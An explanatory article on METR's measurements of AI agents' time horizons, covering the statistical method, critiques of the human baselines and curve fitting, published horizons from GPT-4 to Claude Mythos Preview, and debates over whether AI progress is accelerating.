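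| Human task time | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

This slope is gentle, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of only 1.5 (2 to the power 0.58) each time the task doubles in length. If *β* were 1 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be 72 minutes instead of 27.

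To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. For Opus 4.5, the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a batch of unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon together.

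### What a 50% horizon does not mean

The tasks used to measure horizons are mostly software work, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do half of all jobs that take a person five hours. Horizons in other fields can be very different. When METR applied the method to tasks that require an agent to see and operate a computer screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

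A 50% success rate on five-hour software tasks can include some tasks the model always passes and others it always fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. Every run gave the same result in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if chance alone decided each run at the success rate the curve predicts. A company with a particular task in mind would therefore learn more by testing the model on it several times than by looking up the model's horizon.

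A manager also can't hand an AI every task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, either because mistakes have serious consequences or because checking the result takes nearly as long as doing the job. The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but the result is meaningless at the extremes. For Opus 4.5, it gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, since the suite has far too few tasks to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 97% one. Kwa estimates that actually measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

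Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work an AI takes over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that a person takes longer to help each time. Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret. People who work on a project for three years talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but METR's tasks involve no such exchanges, so we can't tell from them whether an AI with a "three-year horizon" would need those exchanges.

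### Few long tasks have measured times

The method depends on accurate human times, but these are least reliable for the long tasks that matter most for current models. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

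*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that none of METR's contractors had completed the contributor's task, so the main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had to recruit. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester's honesty but does not trust this way of estimating task length.

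Kwa accepts that many task lengths are rough, but argues that because they span a factor of about 10,000, a task recorded as six hours that really takes three is still in roughly the right place on that scale. When he and his colleagues multiplied each length by a random error of realistic size, the long-run growth rate barely changed.

This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but a much weaker one of a recent model's horizon. Random errors partly cancel, but an error that affects most of the long tasks in the same direction doesn't. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that such an error could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The original suite also had few tasks between one and four hours, the range that the leading models of 2025 moved through. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counts just 14.

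METR has since extended the suite with tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing five attempts at a 100-hour task would take 500 hours of skilled labour, about a fifth of all the human time in the original study, even if everyone finished.

### The people who failed

If three people attempt a task, and one finishes in five hours while the other two give up after eight, METR records five hours, although a typical person evidently needs more. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If so, the estimated horizons of AI models are too low. Survival analysis, a statistical method developed for data such as patients who are still alive when a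 study ends, could treat the two failures as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, which would raise the estimates of task length.

The researchers left out failed attempts because many had causes that don't apply to an AI. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and some seem to have become bored or been interrupted. The pay also encouraged people to make a quick guess or drop a task that was going badly, since they could expect to earn more on the next one.

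Because of these failures, people get a short time horizon when they are scored like an AI model. Kwa and colleagues fitted the usual curve to the contractors' own passes and fails and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low and advise against comparing it with the horizons of models.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how unstable such a comparison can be. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses that of people. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's contractors, so the curves hardly crossed, which produced the absurd figure in the title. The horizon fell to 35.9 minutes under the assumption that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. METR's measure is steadier because it uses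 only the times of people who succeeded, but for the same reason it can't show how often a competent person would have failed.

### Who the people were and how METR paid them

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the sample. METR found its HCAST contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks average about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from three people in one social circle to software engineers as a whole. He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower workers earned more.

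The pay also gave contractors some reason to work quickly. They received $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses that Witkin himself describes. Anyone who succeeded at a task earned half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. The fastest person earned a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, success would add $160 and being fastest another $320, whereas wasting an hour would bring in $80. Contractors with a chance of being fastest therefore had good reason to hurry. Those who expected to finish in the middle had less reason, and no contractor could see how quickly the others were working.

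The objection about the sample is stronger. If METR's contractors are unusually fast, all the task lengths are too short by a similar factor, and more attempts by people from the same networks wouldn't reveal it. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors probably are more skilled than the average software engineer, though Kwa notes that the best engineers at AI companies would be still faster. But a constant factor doesn't affect how quickly horizons double. If typical professionals needed twice as long for every task, every model's horizon would be twice as long. Witkin's objection therefore weakens claims such as "this model does five-hour tasks" more than claims about the rate of progress.

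### Newcomers and people who know the code

METR's tasks require little background knowledge, which makes them fair to both contractors and agents but unlike most jobs. To check how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared completion times for a handful of real repairs to one of METR's own code projects. Contractors new to the code took five to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers.

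One of the repairs involved writing simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The AI models (GPT-4o, o1 and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) failed in all of about 30 runs, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but is much less so for a 93-minute one. Across the handful of repairs, the contractors' times were a reasonable guide to which ones the models could do, while the maintainers' times were a poor one. The experiment was small and the models are now old, so the exact ratio between the two groups' times shouldn't be given much weight.

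METR therefore advises people to read a "two-hour task" as something a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. This greatly changes what a horizon means in practice. If the ratio from these repairs held generally, a task that takes a newcomer five hours would take someone who knows the project about 17 minutes to an hour.

### Time as a stand-in for difficulty

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the time a task takes a person, however well measured, depends on too many unrelated things to measure how difficult the task is for a machine. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes a person longer if the passage is longer or if its alphabet marks word breaks in an unfamiliar way. On METR's graph, GPT-4 has a horizon of four minutes. Marcus and Davis think one could assemble two sets of counting and question-answering tasks that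 GPT-4 passes half the time, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes. In that case, the four minutes would mostly reflect METR's choice of tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the average success rate of all their models. Part of this strong relationship comes from pooling questions that take seconds with projects that take hours. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter named chelsea calculated that time accounts for 48% of the variation within HCAST alone and 27% within SWAA. Human time separates a one-minute task from a one-day task quite well, but it is much worse at predicting which of two one-hour tasks an AI will find harder.

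Part of the remaining variation comes from what Kwa and colleagues call "messiness". They listed 16 features that make real work harder than a typical test, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone or the need to coordinate in real time, and gave each task a point for every feature it had. HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 points and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Witkin argues that METR's headline should have been the results on the messier half of the tasks, where no model in the original study had a success rate above 30%. Kwa and colleagues reply that success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others. Both can be right, since Witkin is talking about the level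 of performance and METR about its growth.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the models' results and let the relationship between time and difficulty bend to fit the data. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was scarcely harder for the models than a three-minute one. An increase in horizon from three to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph.

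The flat stretch may partly reflect how people spend their time. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This lengthens the task for a person without making it much harder for a model.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the two methods' curves were nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's graph seems to track the models'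 overall ability on the suite accurately, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

Marcus and Davis have more support outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time was a poor predictor of which questions a model would answer correctly. Kwa reports that OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance programming jobs and its models' success at them, although higher-priced jobs should take more hours. He says he still doesn't know why.

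### How much the fitted curve matters

Even with perfectly accurate task lengths, METR would have to choose how to fit the curve, and in March 2026 it corrected one such choice. Until then, its program had fitted *h* and *β* to an agent's results with a penalty proportional to *β*². Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep a fitted curve from following noise, but here it made every curve too shallow.

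A strong model passes most of the suite, and few tasks are long enough to show where it starts to fail. A shallower curve fitted to those passes reaches 50% at a greater task length. When METR removed the penalty, which had flattened the curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The penalty had also made 80% horizons too short for models in general. The Opus 4.5 figures in the worked example predate the correction, so the *β* of 0.58 is probably a little low.

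The mistake prompted METR's Alexander Barry to look for other choices that might matter. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours, and so was the most sensitive to such choices. In one test he altered the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

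This happens because the logistic curve predicts that a strong model will pass very short tasks almost every time. If the model occasionally fails one, the fit can make that failure less improbable only by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Once those failures are removed, the curve can be steeper, and the 50% point moves back. The 80% horizon moved in the expected direction, nearly doubling to over two hours.

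Barry then tried about a dozen other curves. One gave even the easiest task a small chance of failure. Another, from survival analysis, was a more flexible relative of the constant-failure-rate curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. He then held out one task family at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same *β* for every model predicted them best, and Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that it does better than a separate *β* for each.

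The 80% horizons are less settled than the 50% horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, and concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Barry's alternatives mostly suggest that METR understates them. Because analysts disagree even about the direction of the error, 80% horizons are better used to compare models than to decide which tasks to delegate.

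Errors in the task lengths also affect the curve. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is about four. Some of the longest tasks are probably there because their lengths were overestimated, which gives models near the limit of the suite too much credit. To estimate the effect, Barry added further simulated errors, measured how much the horizon grew, and projected backwards to a suite with no errors. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but he warns that the true effect on leading models could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

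Barry also left out the tasks that METR had published, about 15% of the suite, since models might have seen them in training. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because it had done so well on four of the excluded tasks, which came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is strong at this type of problem in general, so Barry doesn't treat the drop as a sign of cheating.

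| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Public tasks left out and lengths adjusted | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The test without public tasks only partly addresses Witkin's worry about memorised solutions. He cites METR's acknowledgement that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, and some of these may be tasks that METR never published and the test therefore did not exclude.

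Most of Barry's results fall within METR's reported margins of error, which often extend from half to double the estimate. But nearly all of them are lower than the published value, so the differences don't look random. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours. When a model passes most of them, the results barely constrain the right-hand side of the curve, and METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

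## What the time-horizon measurements show, 2019 to 2026

METR's first published result was that the horizon of the best model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR cautioned that it was unclear how this growth corresponded to real-world effects. The models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as assisting an executive remotely.

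METR has since tested newer models, enlarged its task suite and corrected its fitting program, so some models have two or three published horizons. The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets where available. The two middle columns come from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction. The last column uses METR's chart after the correction, mostly with the rounded figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

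| Model and release date | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | about 4 min |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | – |
| o1, December 2024 | – | – | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
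| o3, April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | about 3 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 122 min (59–252) | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 173 min (81–411) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | – |
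| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | – | – | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | – | – | about 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | – | – | at least 16 hours, marked unreliable |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. Opus 4.6's is more than a thousand times longer.

METR warns that its time-horizon series is not a complete record of the most capable models, because the group has limited capacity and skips some releases. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon.

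A model can also set a record at 50% success without setting one at 80%. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon yet, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Mythos Preview later reached about four hours at 80%, according to METR's chart as cited in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Some of that increase probably comes from the March correction, which generally lengthened 80% horizons.

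### How new tasks changed the trend

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73. The new suite has 228 tasks, including 102 unchanged from the original. The tasks METR removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. All the added tasks were HCAST tasks that were not in the original study and later passed METR's quality checks. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, a platform it had built in 2023, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

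Either change could have altered the results, so METR ran five models on the original tasks under both platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same horizon under both platforms. So most of the difference between the table's two middle columns comes from the tasks and ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly better under Vivaria, whose prompts and tools may have suited them.

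The additional long tasks made recent estimates more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculates these intervals as if it knew every task's length exactly, and the number of long tasks with measured human times fell from six to five.

The new suite also made the trend steeper. It lowered the estimated horizons of GPT-4's two versions by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. GPT-5 came out 29 months after the first GPT-4. On the original suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes between these two models, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new suite, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes between the same two models, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months.

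METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also notes that the new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 falls within the old estimate's margin of error. This is limited reassurance, because the margin describes how much the result might move if METR replaced every task, and about two-thirds of the new suite came from the old one.

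### Three start dates and three growth rates

To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster doubling. If growth has sped up, a line fitted from 2024 onward gives a shorter doubling time than one fitted from 2019, which includes the slower early years.

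| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on Time Horizon 1.1 | A 12-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6 times | 43 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 209 hours |

The first row hardly changed between suites, partly because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and instead combined their old values with the new ones. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, which would happen if the trend bends upwards.

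The projections in the last two columns are simple arithmetic, and they depend heavily on the start date. After one year, they are roughly one, two and five 40-hour working weeks. After two years, they range from about 160 hours (a month of work) at the slowest rate to about 3,600 hours (nearly two years of work) at the fastest.

No starting date for the trend line is clearly the right one. The line since 2019 uses the most data but includes a period before companies trained models heavily to reason at length. The line since 2024 is closer to current practice but depends on few models, so a single noisy value near its end can tilt it. METR's original study suggested that doubling might have sped up to once every three to five months in 2024. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported that estimate, and the current pace is about tenfold a year.

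METR compared its exponential trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with linear and hyperbolic growth. In linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. The exponential trend fitted much better than either. But the comparison covered only models released up to March 2025, so it left out most of the models behind the apparent speed-up.

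METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can move the estimated maximum almost anywhere, and no one can use the measurements to predict when growth will slow.

### The ceiling of the suite

Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. At the growth rate since 2023, horizons would take about 16 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. METR's David Rein responded to the excitement by writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be real or a statistical artefact.

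The cause was a shortage of tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less.

The same shortage affected the measurement of Claude Mythos Preview a few months later. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included its warning about values above 16 hours. Models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours could produce much the same results on this suite. The measurement therefore supports the claim that Mythos Preview's horizon is long but doesn't establish how much progress the model represents over Opus 4.6. *Faster, Please!*, a newsletter on economic growth, reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that many observers on social media took the result as a sign of surprisingly rapid progress, and that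 one post suggested AI was "taking off".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had expected this difficulty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, she described agents that had written a web browser, built a C compiler and ported a very large game, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results had faults but were better than most people had expected, and better than a naive reading of the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. With ten months of 2026 left, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She thought her colleagues might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through December.

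The browser and compiler projects are weaker evidence than a measured horizon because they show what an agent achieved on a few chosen projects, not how often it would succeed on a varied set. They suggest that an agent can sometimes build a very well-specified program even when it can't complete other work of the same length.

### The update of November 2026

METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development.

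METR added more open-ended tasks as well as much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's account of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities kept improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The same account says that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the rate since 2023 on the larger suite. A reader who compares the two figures as if they covered the same period could see a speed-up, or miss one, only because the start dates differ.

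The longer tasks address the shortage that made the Mythos Preview result hard to interpret. They also make the scale depend more on estimates of human time, which were already the weakest part of Time Horizon 1.1. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. He said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

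Nine days after the update, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. The analysis replaced METR's fixed length for each task with a range based on how many people attempted it, how many failed and whether anyone finished. This widened the uncertainty intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

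The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. As with METR's unusually skilled contractors, an error that affects all task lengths equally doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler identifies one error that would. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more capable than those who attempted the easier ones, and METR's public data can't rule this out.

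The time horizon doubled 7.5 times in the 35 months between GPT-4 (four minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), or once every 4.7 months. To see how large this effect could be, suppose the people who did the 12-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the four-minute tasks. If the slower group had done both, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 24 hours, which adds one doubling and shortens the doubling time to 4.1 months. Even a twofold mismatch between the groups would change the doubling time less than the choice between starting in 2023 and starting in 2024.

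### Horizons in other fields

METR's figures for software don't transfer directly to other work. In a 2025 follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

A field with much shorter time horizons than software can be only a few years behind if its horizons grow equally fast. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is a delay of about two to two and a half years. A field with horizons a thousand times shorter would need ten doublings, or 3.6 years, to reach software's current level. These estimates assume that each field's horizons keep growing at the same rate as software's, which is least certain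 for work whose results are hard to check.

Horizons also depend on whether a model can write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Current models usually do this, but *Think Fast* measured how well models perform when they must answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the same tasks to GPT-6 Astra and estimates its 50% horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI's separate estimate, for mathematics alone, is 30 minutes.

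These figures are far below the horizons of agents that can reason in writing, use tools and correct their mistakes, so they don't belong on the same graph. They are useful here as a test of extrapolation. Using models released between 2019 and April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median prediction that horizons without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, had probably passed seven minutes and perhaps 30. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the tasks, a problem METR also had with Mythos Preview.

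### Whether growth has sped up

In the first table's corrected figures, the time horizon grew from about four minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 over 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. It then grew to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 over the next 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were only five hours, the bottom of its interval, the second doubling time would be 4.8 months. Lee is right to be cautious about the last few points, but noise in the Opus 4.6 value alone doesn't remove the speed-up.

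Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate in the same way. Models take that test without external tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models appeared, too few to detect a change in pace with much confidence.

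Reinforcement learning may plausibly explain both the speed-up and its uneven spread. It works best when a program can check the answer, which is often possible in programming and mathematics. METR's horizon tasks can also be checked this way, so growth in horizons probably overstates progress on work that no program can grade.

The same explanation is a reason to expect a slowdown. A company that uses one per cent of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold fairly easily. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase would require much more computing power in total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

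METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

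METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree at least in part. Naam reports that they find the increased pace of spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would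 make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

### Whether hours can measure growth in ability

Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) objects to the whole discussion of whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. It argues that claiming AI is improving exponentially, or has made a small step, requires an interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since one more degree Celsius is the same increase wherever it occurs, but AI ability does not. Benchmark scores and similar measures track something related to ability, but the same gain in score may represent more improvement at one point on the scale than at another.

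Progress across the same models can appear to accelerate, hold steady or slow, depending on the measure. If three successive models have time horizons of one, two and four hours, the second improvement is twice the first in hours but equal to it in doublings. If the same models solve 50%, 60% and 65% of a test, the second improvement is half the first. All three measures rank the models in the same order.

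Human time has an advantage over a percentage score because an hour means something outside the test. If a model's horizon doubles, the model has an even chance at tasks that take people twice as long as before. Lewis's objection applies to the further claims that the model's ability doubled, or that going from four to eight hours is the same improvement as going from one to two. METR's tasks give a reason to doubt those claims, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a 25-minute task was barely harder for models than a three-minute one.

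Their ability scores, which don't use human time, nearly match METR's horizons after rescaling, so the steeper trend since 2024 is unlikely to be merely a product of converting results into minutes. But the scores depend on assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, so they can't supply the neutral scale that Lewis says is missing. The lack of a neutral scale may not matter much to someone who wants to know when an agent could take on a week-long software task, but it matters more to anyone who extends a straight line to predict when AI will reach human-level or superhuman ability.

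### From measured horizons to forecasts

People do use the line this way. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this description and disputes it. He thinks the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, because its tasks are much tidier than real work. Marcus and Ernest Davis made a similar complaint in 2025, when people on social media were extrapolating the graph to predict that AI would do most of the "messiest" tasks longer than an hour reasonably well within 12 months.

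Since METR's suite stopped giving reliable values for the strongest models, some forecasters have estimated horizons indirectly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Naam describes a rule of thumb, based on the models METR measured, that about five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

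This extrapolation assumes that the relationship between the index and horizons continues beyond the models used to establish it, and that Anthropic's index behaves like Epoch AI's. A ten-point error in the index would change the estimate by a factor of four. Even so, the estimate is much lower than the fast scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025. On a scale like METR's, that scenario had AI completing software tasks by late 2026 that take people several months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts. *Think Fast* erred in the other direction, which suggests that extrapolated horizons can be far off whether they assume fast or slow growth.

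Naam's main objection is that horizons estimated from the index are much longer than those in company records of research tasks. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those gaps are about five doublings, so if both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, real-work horizons would reach today's estimates in less than two years. Naam argues that it will take longer, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October, which widened the gap. A few months of records from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but they do test the assumption that the ratio between the two horizons stays constant.

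Cotra raises the opposite possibility in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing for herself and not for METR. If better AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI sooner, the doubling time keeps shrinking and a straight line on METR's graph would underestimate future progress. She calculates that naively extrapolating the acceleration at Anthropic implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year, but this conclusion depends on the acceleration continuing to compound. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the assessment and it had no confidence in the finding.

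## Experiments that vary task length and budget

METR calculates a time horizon by comparing an agent's results on short tasks with its results on different, longer tasks. The longer tasks may also need rarer knowledge or leave more room for misunderstanding, so researchers can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra failure comes from length itself. To find out, they lengthen a task while changing as little else as possible, or keep the task the same and change how much time or money the agent may spend on it.

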